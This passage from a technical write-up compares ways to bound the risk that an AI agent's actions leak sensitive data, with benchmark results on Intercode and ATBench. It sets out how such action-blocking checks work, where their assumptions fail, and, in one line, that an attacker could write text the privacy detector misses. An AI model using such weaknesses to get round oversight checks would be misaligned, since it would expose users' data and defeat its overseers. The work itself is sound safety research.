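| 0.5 | 0.702 | 0.830 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.636 | 0.939 | 1.000 |

Both simulations assume that the facts are independent, but the second blocks far more violations. Much of the first one's poor performance therefore comes from using random values inside the intervals.

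A "violation" in these tests is an action whose exact worst-case risk exceeds the threshold, whether or not any data would really leak. Any method that never underestimates the worst case must block all violations, so the scores of 1.000 follow from the proof. The share of blocked actions that were violations is more informative, and for the semidefinite program it was at least 98% on both benchmarks at all three thresholds. The program took 0.22 seconds on average for Intercode and 0.30 for ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline, an earlier tool that also allows for correlation. It was slower than Praline on a third set of tasks, about leaks through shared memory in cryptographic software, taking 1.9 seconds against 0.33.

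Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. If sensitive files tend to occur together, the chance that at least one of several files is sensitive is lower than independence implies. When the researchers made all the input files positively correlated and set the threshold to 0.2, only 61% of the actions blocked by the simulation were violations, compared with 98% of those blocked by the semidefinite program.

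An interval Markov chain requires each probability to stay inside its interval after every history, while the linear program only requires the overall probability of each fact to be inside its interval and lets one fact determine another completely. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice and each run fails with a probability of at most 0.1, the interval chain gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability that both fail, and the linear program gives 0.1. The higher figure is right if the tool misses the same names both times. To cover that case, the interval chain would need a second interval for the probability of failure after a first failure, and that probability could be close to 1.

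The weaker assumption gives looser bounds over long runs. If each of 20 steps has at most a 0.05 chance of causing a leak, an interval chain gives a total risk of at most 0.64. The linear program gives 1, because the leaks might never coincide. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this drift toward 1 as their main limitation. The gap between the two bounds is larger still when harm requires several errors in a row. For the earlier agent whose history fixes its error rate, intervals gave a bound of 8 in a million on three errors in a row. Given only that each error has an overall probability of 0.01, the linear program would give 1 in 100.

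The linear program suits tools whose error rates come from a general test set, since such a test doesn't measure how one failure affects the next. The program also assumes that an attacker can't change those rates, for instance by writing text that the privacy detector is known to miss. A tester can measure the probabilities of the agent's own decisions separately in each state and after different histories, and the interval chain uses that extra information to get its tighter bound.
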